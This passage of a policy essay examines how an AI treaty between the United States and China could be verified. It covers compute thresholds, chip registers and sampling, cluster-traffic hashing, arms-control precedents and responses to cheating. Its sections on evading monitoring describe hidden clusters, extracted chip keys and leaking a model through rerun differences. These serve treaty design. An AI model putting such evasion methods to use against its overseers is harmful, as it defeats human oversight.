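| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 years |

These times assume the same chip speed as the compute account. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty to ban large training runs, assume chips 2.5 times as fast, which would cut the 290 days to 116.

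Inspectors would also have many more sites to search if they had to cover smaller ones. By one estimate from 2023, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, but between 10,000 and 30,000 used more than 0.1 MW.

These comparisons assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. An underwater site could house a run on 100,000 chips, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), but large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs, which are extremely difficult underwater. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because deliveries and commuting staff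 would attract no attention.

Such a building would still need electricity. Scher and colleagues note that satellites can photograph transmission lines, and that aluminium smelters use about as much power as large data centres. Inspectors might therefore visit every smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted it into a data centre. They could also use electricity records, which governments generally consider less sensitive than other intelligence.

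### Tracking chips and scattered training

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for the buildings that house them. Few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it until it is destroyed.

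Inspectors would not have to see every chip each time. If 1% of the chips on a register had gone missing, asking to see 300 at random would give a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% were missing, inspectors would have to ask for 3,000 to have the same chance. In a country with a million registered chips, those percentages would amount to 10,000 and 1,000 missing chips.

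Chips could also help prove where they are. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the key is within 1,500 km of the server. But a smuggler who extracts the key, which MIRI warns could happen with current chips, can use another device to answer in the chip's place.

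Chips sold before an agreement are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, an American research group, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. One per cent of that million would be enough to build a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days.

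Governments could start practising verification now by looking for smuggled chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls to test methods that an AI agreement might later adopt. Auditors could check whether sellers had properly identified their customers, compare a buyer's stated use with its line of business, and examine how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. These checks can uncover smuggling but do not stop it by themselves.

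A government might also spread one training run over many small sites instead of building a large one. Scher and Thiergart think that sites of 5,000 chips could combine for a large run, so inspectors may need to monitor fairly small data centres. They also suggest limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that the 128 chips in a group could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connections would still carry answers to users, which are mostly short pieces of text, but training across many groups would slow down sharply. Better methods for training over slow connections would make this limit less effective.

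### Keeping secrets while proving compliance

Inspectors who re-run training need the model's weights, data and code. To keep these secret, Baker and colleagues propose a secure computing facility that both countries guard. The inspecting country supplies and operates the chips so that the other country cannot rig the test. The inspected country controls everything that leaves the building so that, ideally, the inspectors leave with only a pass or fail result.

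*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose what goes into such a facility. A device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world would compute a hash of the passing data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. The inspectors could then pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data and show in the secure facility which declared job it came from. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

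Neither country would have to trust the other's electronics, because glass splitters, which contain no electronics, would send each side a copy of the signals. The operator could then confirm that only hashes reached the inspectors. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Their design aims to stop an operator from secretly getting the results of forbidden work out of a monitored data centre. It does not stop the work itself, and it has a large gap. AI models can give slightly different answers when someone reruns a job, and an operator could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator with 200,000 chips at a site could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Software that makes a model give exactly the same answer every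 time could close much of the gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software.

Once someone has copied a model's weights, they may need only a few chips to run it, too few for most of the six layers to detect. Scher and Thiergart would therefore use strong security to keep weights inside known data centres and monitor those centres closely. This could limit the spread of future models if it started before anyone copied their weights.

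Even if all the devices worked, inspectors would learn where the data centres were, how many chips they held and how busy they were. If a model failed a test for whether it could help make weapons, a rival would learn from the result that it could. Sensors may also reveal more than anyone intends. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used similar electrical and magnetic signals to reconstruct a model's design and weights, and have recovered users' text from other traces of a model's activity. The two countries would have to agree on who could keep the raw readings as well as where to put the sensors.

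### Better algorithms and old thresholds

Better algorithms weaken any compute limit over time, which is why the draft treaty to ban large runs also restricts research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found algorithms becoming two to six times more efficient each year. At three times a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The range of estimates makes a large difference to what a hidden cluster could do:

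| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time on 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years |
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 days |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days |

The last row comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compared models that reached similar abilities with different amounts of compute. Its median estimate was that the compute needed for a given ability fell about tenfold a year, but individual estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper called the method quite unreliable.

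*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some algorithmic improvements help large models far more than small ones. At very small scales, a decade of progress might have made training only about 20 times more efficient, compared with an earlier study's estimate of 22,000 times. A cheat with a small cluster might therefore gain less than the table suggests, although the clusters in the table are far larger than the scale at which the gain was 20-fold. At larger scales, most of the measured gains came from the switch to the transformer design.

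Inspectors could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would then have to find smaller clusters and explain smaller gaps in their accounts. Baker and colleagues think verification could help monitor the most advanced models and give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. They do not think it can hold back a given ability indefinitely. If governments needed longer, they could also restrict chip production and some research, though this would have considerable drawbacks.

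Verification that depends on new chips may arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate that the missing chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Even on the shorter schedule, if the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would by then have fallen by a factor of about 400. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years and attach it to existing chips. Until then, they argue, inspectors with enough access to data centres could often substitute for the missing technology.

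## What the treaty record shows and how far it applies to AI

No government has yet used these tools to check a rival's promise about AI, so the evidence on how states behave under verification comes from older agreements.

| Agreement and what it limited | How others checked | Main violation | Time to detection | Who found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty: nationwide missile defence | Satellites | Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | About 4 years | American satellite | Six years of dispute, then demolition |
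| Biological Weapons Convention: all biological weapons | No formal checks | Large secret Soviet programme | About 17 years | Defector | Almost no penalty |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty: nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Seismometers | None established | – | – | Joint measurements in 1988 undercut American accusations |
| INF Treaty: ground-launched missiles, 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors until 2001, satellites throughout | Russian 9M729 missile | About 5 years from the first tests | American intelligence | American withdrawal in 2019 |
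| NPT, Iraq: nuclear weapons | Inspectors at declared sites | Secret uranium enrichment | Years, until the 1991 war | Inspectors with new powers | Wider inspection rights |
| NPT, North Korea: nuclear weapons | Inspectors | Undeclared plutonium | Less than a year from the first inspections | Inspectors | A freeze, then withdrawal and a bomb |
| 2015 Iran deal: uranium enrichment | Inspectors and continuous monitoring | Open breaches after the United States left | Almost none | Inspectors | Failed talks, then air strikes |
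| Chemical Weapons Convention, Syria: all chemical weapons | Inspectors | False declaration | About a year to serious doubts, 12 to the hidden bombs | Inspectors | Air strikes and suspended rights |
| New START: long-range nuclear weapons | Inspectors, data exchange, satellites | Russian refusal of inspections | None | American government | The United States withheld data, and the treaty expired |
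| Test ban treaty, not in force: all nuclear explosions | Worldwide sensor network | Alleged Chinese test in 2020, unproven | – | – | Dispute continues |

Detection was quickest where inspectors already had access. They exposed North Korea's false plutonium declaration within a year of starting work and soon doubted Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. Where outsiders had no right to look, they took much longer to detect violations, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iraq's secret enrichment. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is a partial exception, since nobody can hide a radar that large for long.

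Even when detection was slow, it often came soon enough. Other governments knew about the Soviet radar years before it could work, about North Korea's plutonium years before the country tested a bomb, and about Russia's 9M729 missile years before Russia deployed it. The claim that nobody will notice cheating until it is too late fits the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iraq before 1991, where inspectors were not checking undeclared sites.

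Treaties have a much worse record of correcting violations than of detecting them. Krasnoyarsk is the only case in which a government completely undid a violation without first losing a war, and that government wanted another treaty with the country that had caught it. North Korea resumed the plutonium programme it had frozen, and Syria used chemical weapons again after being bombed for using them. The record supports Iklé's doubts about what happens after detection more than it supports the claim that cheats stay hidden.

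Agreements also failed when governments openly left or suspended them. The United States left the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal, North Korea left the NPT, and Russia suspended New START. Inspectors can't prevent a government from leaving an AI treaty either, but the other parties could use the inspectors' records to estimate what it had when it left.

### Why some treaties had stronger checks

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tested whether the most dangerous weapons get the strictest checks. They scored 31 agreements in a database at Uppsala University from 0 to 100 on six features. Four carried the most weight: how many kinds of check the agreement had, how much access inspectors got, whether inspections were automatic or a state could delay or refuse them, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks covered. The other two were the independence of the inspectors and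 any provisions on national technical means.

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, with large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, scored 36, above the high-risk average. START I, a 1991 American–Soviet treaty on long-range weapons, scored highest (59), followed by New START (57), the INF Treaty (54) and the Iran deal (49).

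Wan and colleagues attribute these high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union each had the incentive and the power to demand strict checks from the other. That doesn't fit the Iran deal well, since Iran accepted nuclear limits in exchange for sanctions relief. A weaker party will apparently admit inspectors if it gets enough in return. The three highest-scoring treaties also involved the same two rivals, so something else about their relationship could explain the scores.

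The score measures what an agreement provides for, not whether anyone cheated or got caught. New START has the second-highest score, but its inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the study came out of a two-day research event. An online tool lets readers adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and checks triggered by specified events more readily than deep access to models and training data. They are probably right, but they also conclude that access and triggers matter most when political conditions make cheating likely. The agreements that governments find easiest to sign might therefore be the least effective against a party acting in bad faith.

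### The case for borrowing from nuclear verification

AI chips share some of the properties that make uranium and plutonium controllable. Few companies can make the best ones, and running large numbers of them requires conspicuous buildings and a lot of power. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are generally sceptical of the nuclear comparison but accept this part of it. They wrote that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for advanced AI.

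For each likely objection to verification, Baker asks whether nuclear negotiators overcame something as difficult. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are. But nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers even told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. Inspections would cost money and interrupt work, but if they covered only large data centres, rough calculations put the cost at or below what states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

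Baker's conclusion depends on engineers first developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited verification system that they could expand quickly. Nuclear verification offers good precedent for starting small. Safeguards began with research reactors and spread to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers let inspectors see their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

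When Baker wrote in 2023, AI security was a fairly low priority for governments, so they were unlikely to accept burdensome checks. Their interest has since grown much faster than preparations for a treaty. The hardware a treaty most needs is still immature, and the US–China incident channel gives neither country any inspection rights.

### Where AI differs

Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda argued in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that nothing in nuclear history resembles a company releasing a powerful, general and improvable technology to the public. Gibbons quotes them in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) and adds that the head of an AI company can decide alone to release such a technology, much as an American president can order a nuclear launch. The harm from a released model comes later, through the people who use it.

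A country that exports nuclear technology has to move reactors, fuel and scientists, which other countries are likely to notice. Anyone can copy a model without leaving such a trail, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little further training. Copying also makes violations harder to reverse. The United States could confirm by satellite that the Krasnoyarsk radar had come down, and inspectors could watch the SS-20s being destroyed, but no inspector could confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a forbidden model. The closest precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, since a laboratory can regrow its stock from one vial. Because an AI treaty could not reliably eliminate a forbidden model once it existed, it would have to prevent the model from being trained.

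Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations without separating plutonium or enriching uranium to bomb grade. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries meant to keep them from taking those steps. There is no similar line between a model that helps chemists find drugs and one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent.

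Negotiators could use a compute threshold as an artificial line, much like the 3.67% enrichment limit for Iran, which physics didn't dictate. But the physics of a bomb doesn't change, while the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. NATO offered talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1979, and the treaty followed eight years later. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a threshold proposed at the start of an eight-year process would be about 6,600 times too high by the signing. An AI treaty would need a procedure for changing its limits without a new negotiation each time.

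Private companies hold most AI secrets. In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Chemical weapons inspectors have worked in private plants since 1997, so company ownership doesn't rule out inspection, but the proposed biological weapons protocol failed partly because of fears for commercial secrets. Klyman and Piliero also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would stop a government from blaming a violation on a company it had failed to control.

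Permitted and forbidden activities often looked alike under the older treaties as well. Inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by a 20-centimetre difference in one stage, but nobody has found a remote way to tell a very small nuclear test from a legal experiment. Similarly, early experiments suggest that sensors can distinguish AI training from ordinary use, but not a harmless training run from a dangerous one of the same size.

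Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium that suppliers can withhold. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China despite American controls, and Chinese companies may eventually make comparable ones. This is a serious objection to a suppliers' club that tries to keep AI from everyone else, but it matters less for a treaty between the United States and China, which would have to count chips rather than deny them. Under the INF Treaty, the Americans watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory rather than relying on the Soviet Union being unable to build missiles. Inspectors could monitor a Chinese chip factory in a similar way.

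Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas even one old nuclear bomb changes a country's position. If so, a treaty could tolerate some cheating, because a slightly better secret model would bring only a slight advantage. That would make the treaty easier to verify by Nitze's standard. However, Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead.

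They would rather use standards bodies, such as the one that sets rules for civil aviation. Klyman and Piliero favour limits on behaviour, and suggest adapting an American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea so that countries announce large training runs. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than any international framework. These measures could reduce accidents and misuse, but would reveal little about a rival's secret project. Although Panda and McKeon criticise the nuclear comparison, they single out verification as an area where nuclear experience is useful.

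The differences between nuclear weapons and AI can also be informative. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some used that history to identify policies that would fail for AI, which doesn't require the two technologies to be much alike.

### Do rivals sign only when they are equal?

Even a verifiable treaty needs two governments that want it. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that the United States and China will not want one yet. In McGuire's reading, rivals have limited strategically important weapons only when they were roughly equal, or when one had concluded it could not win. China still believes it can overtake the United States, so McGuire would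 have Washington first persuade Beijing that it can't catch up, and then negotiate.

Most of the American–Soviet treaties fit. SALT II, START I and New START set equal ceilings. SALT I, signed in 1972, left the Soviet Union with more missiles but did not limit warheads per missile, where the United States was ahead. The INF Treaty, however, was lopsided because the Soviet Union gave up far more missiles than the United States. McGuire attributes this to Gorbachev's belief that his country could no longer afford the arms race.

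The 1963 test ban fits less well. The United States then had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and Moscow was still trying to catch up. McGuire points out that both countries had already done many tests. The treaty also left underground testing legal, so both could keep improving their weapons. The ban suggests that unequal rivals can agree on a limit that leaves the main competition open.

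The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a harder test of McGuire's rule, although the treaty had five members and the rule covers only agreements between two countries. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan therefore accepted 60% of the American total. Its navy minister doubted that the country could afford a building race against the United States, which supports McGuire. But Japan, like Iran in 2015, also received compensation that helped make up for unequal limits. The United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific.

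Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites the naval treaty as a warning that harmless talks can lead to binding limits, which would let other countries catch up with American AI companies. For the parity argument, the treaty shows that a weaker power may sign an unequal deal and leave once it feels stronger.

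Whether the United States and China are near parity in AI depends on the measure, because the American lead is modest in models and large in chips. McGuire puts American laboratories six months to a year ahead. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* also puts the lag at a matter of months and says it has narrowed substantially. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, writes that China produces only about 4% as much AI computing power as America does and gets most of what it uses from American chips that are smuggled or rented remotely.

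A treaty's effect on that gap depends on what it restricts. Suppose China is nine months behind. If both countries promise never to train a model above a certain size, the United States reaches the limit first and China reaches it nine months later. Most of the American lead then disappears, which makes a cap unattractive to the United States. If both instead develop AI at half their present speed, China needs 18 months to reach the current American level. The lead in time doubles, which makes a slowdown unattractive to China. Goldstein and Salib think China will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently second, so they want to add trade pressure.

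Widening the lead first has its own difficulties. According to Mahmood, American policymakers want a lead of up to two years before negotiating. By then China might be more willing to sign, but the United States would have more to lose by signing. China might also respond to tighter chip controls by working harder on its own chips. And AI would keep advancing during the wait, which is a serious drawback if the treaty is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

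There is still an argument for a larger gap. Hatz describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, while a comfortable leader could be more cautious. But Hatz also recounts the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. By one account, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Beijing could see an AI treaty the same way if the United States proposed it while holding a two-year lead.

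The parity argument is weakest against reciprocal warning. Advance declarations do not cap either country's models, so neither has to give up its position or accept second place.

### What if the winner takes everything?

Some analysts think a large enough AI lead could be decisive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) focuses on nuclear weapons, which have discouraged wars between great powers because each side could retaliate after an attack. If AI could find every missile truck and submarine, the leading state might be able to destroy its rival's weapons before the rival could use them. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that such a state could have an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate others, but they treat whether AI will make this possible as an open question.

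If it does, cheating becomes much more tempting. In the inspection game, deterring a cheat who stands to gain 1,000 and faces a penalty of 30 would require a 97% chance of timely detection. Daley adds that some nuclear treaties rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A government that expects AI to end its vulnerability has less reason to accept such a balance.

But a lead is decisive only if it lasts long enough to use. Even with a better model, the leader would have to build sensors and weapons that can locate submarines and intercept missiles, test them and deploy them in large numbers. If that took three years and the rival was nine months behind, the rival would have a comparable model long before the leader was ready to attack. Secrets also leak. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project and concluded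 that even security as good as that project's would leave rival AI teams close behind.

The argument becomes much stronger if AI takes over AI research. A nine-month lead could then grow instead of shrinking, and the same systems might shorten the time needed to build the weapons. Monitoring under a treaty would have to detect the violation before these effects were well under way.

A decisive prize would also make the world without a treaty more dangerous. Each government would have to assume that the other was trying to win it, and the one that expected to lose might attack first. Panda and McKeon warn that governments facing such high stakes find it hard to disregard worst cases. Only a country confident of safely winning an unrestricted race could treat the size of the prize as a reason to refuse all limits.

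### What a government could do about a violation

The simplest response to a rival's secret training run is to resume training. Suppose a cheat trains a model on 10,000 hidden chips for 100 days, and the other side finds out only on the last day. A country with 100,000 equally fast chips and equally good methods could match the run in ten days. That is far quicker than the American response to the 9M729, but it requires the honest side to keep its chips and engineers ready. China has much less computing power and would take longer to answer an American violation, so it has reason to want earlier warning.

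Matching the violation would restore the balance between the two countries, but not necessarily their safety. If the treaty banned such models because people might lose control of them, building a second one would add to that risk.

The United States could punish Chinese cheating by cutting off chips instead of racing. It can threaten this only if it is selling China chips that China wants, and it already restricts the best ones. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy in December 2026 as a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, though it considers something in between more likely. An agreement might need the bargaining approach, with the United States allowing more sales so that it had something to withhold. But those sales would give China more computing power if it cheated, and chips it had already received would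 keep working after the cut-off. Horowitz and Kahn add that export controls encourage the other country to develop substitutes, which weakens the threat over time.

Sabotage could stop a training run more directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Hatz summarises it, each great power would be able to attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, and that shared vulnerability could deter either from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. The threat would not depend on a treaty, a vote or the other country's consent.

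Such attacks would probably not work as reliably as nuclear retaliation. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so after a cyberattack they might lose only the days of training since the last copy. Bombing the chips would do more damage, but a government could move a saved model to another site. Once the model was finished, attackers would have to find every copy. Mahmood reports that Ukrainian drones badly damaged three Russian data centres, so these buildings are vulnerable. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, while an attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

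Seth Baum and colleagues, in work that Hatz also reviews, suggest almost the reverse policy. They think rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. A government with this policy would try to deter the attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on.

The threat of sabotage could also make inspection harder to arrange. An attacker needs to know which data centre is running the forbidden training, and a chip register would help it find out. Iraq and Iran both had reason to fear that what inspectors learned would guide bombers. China and the United States would have the same reason to keep inspectors away if each had announced that it might attack the other's data centres.
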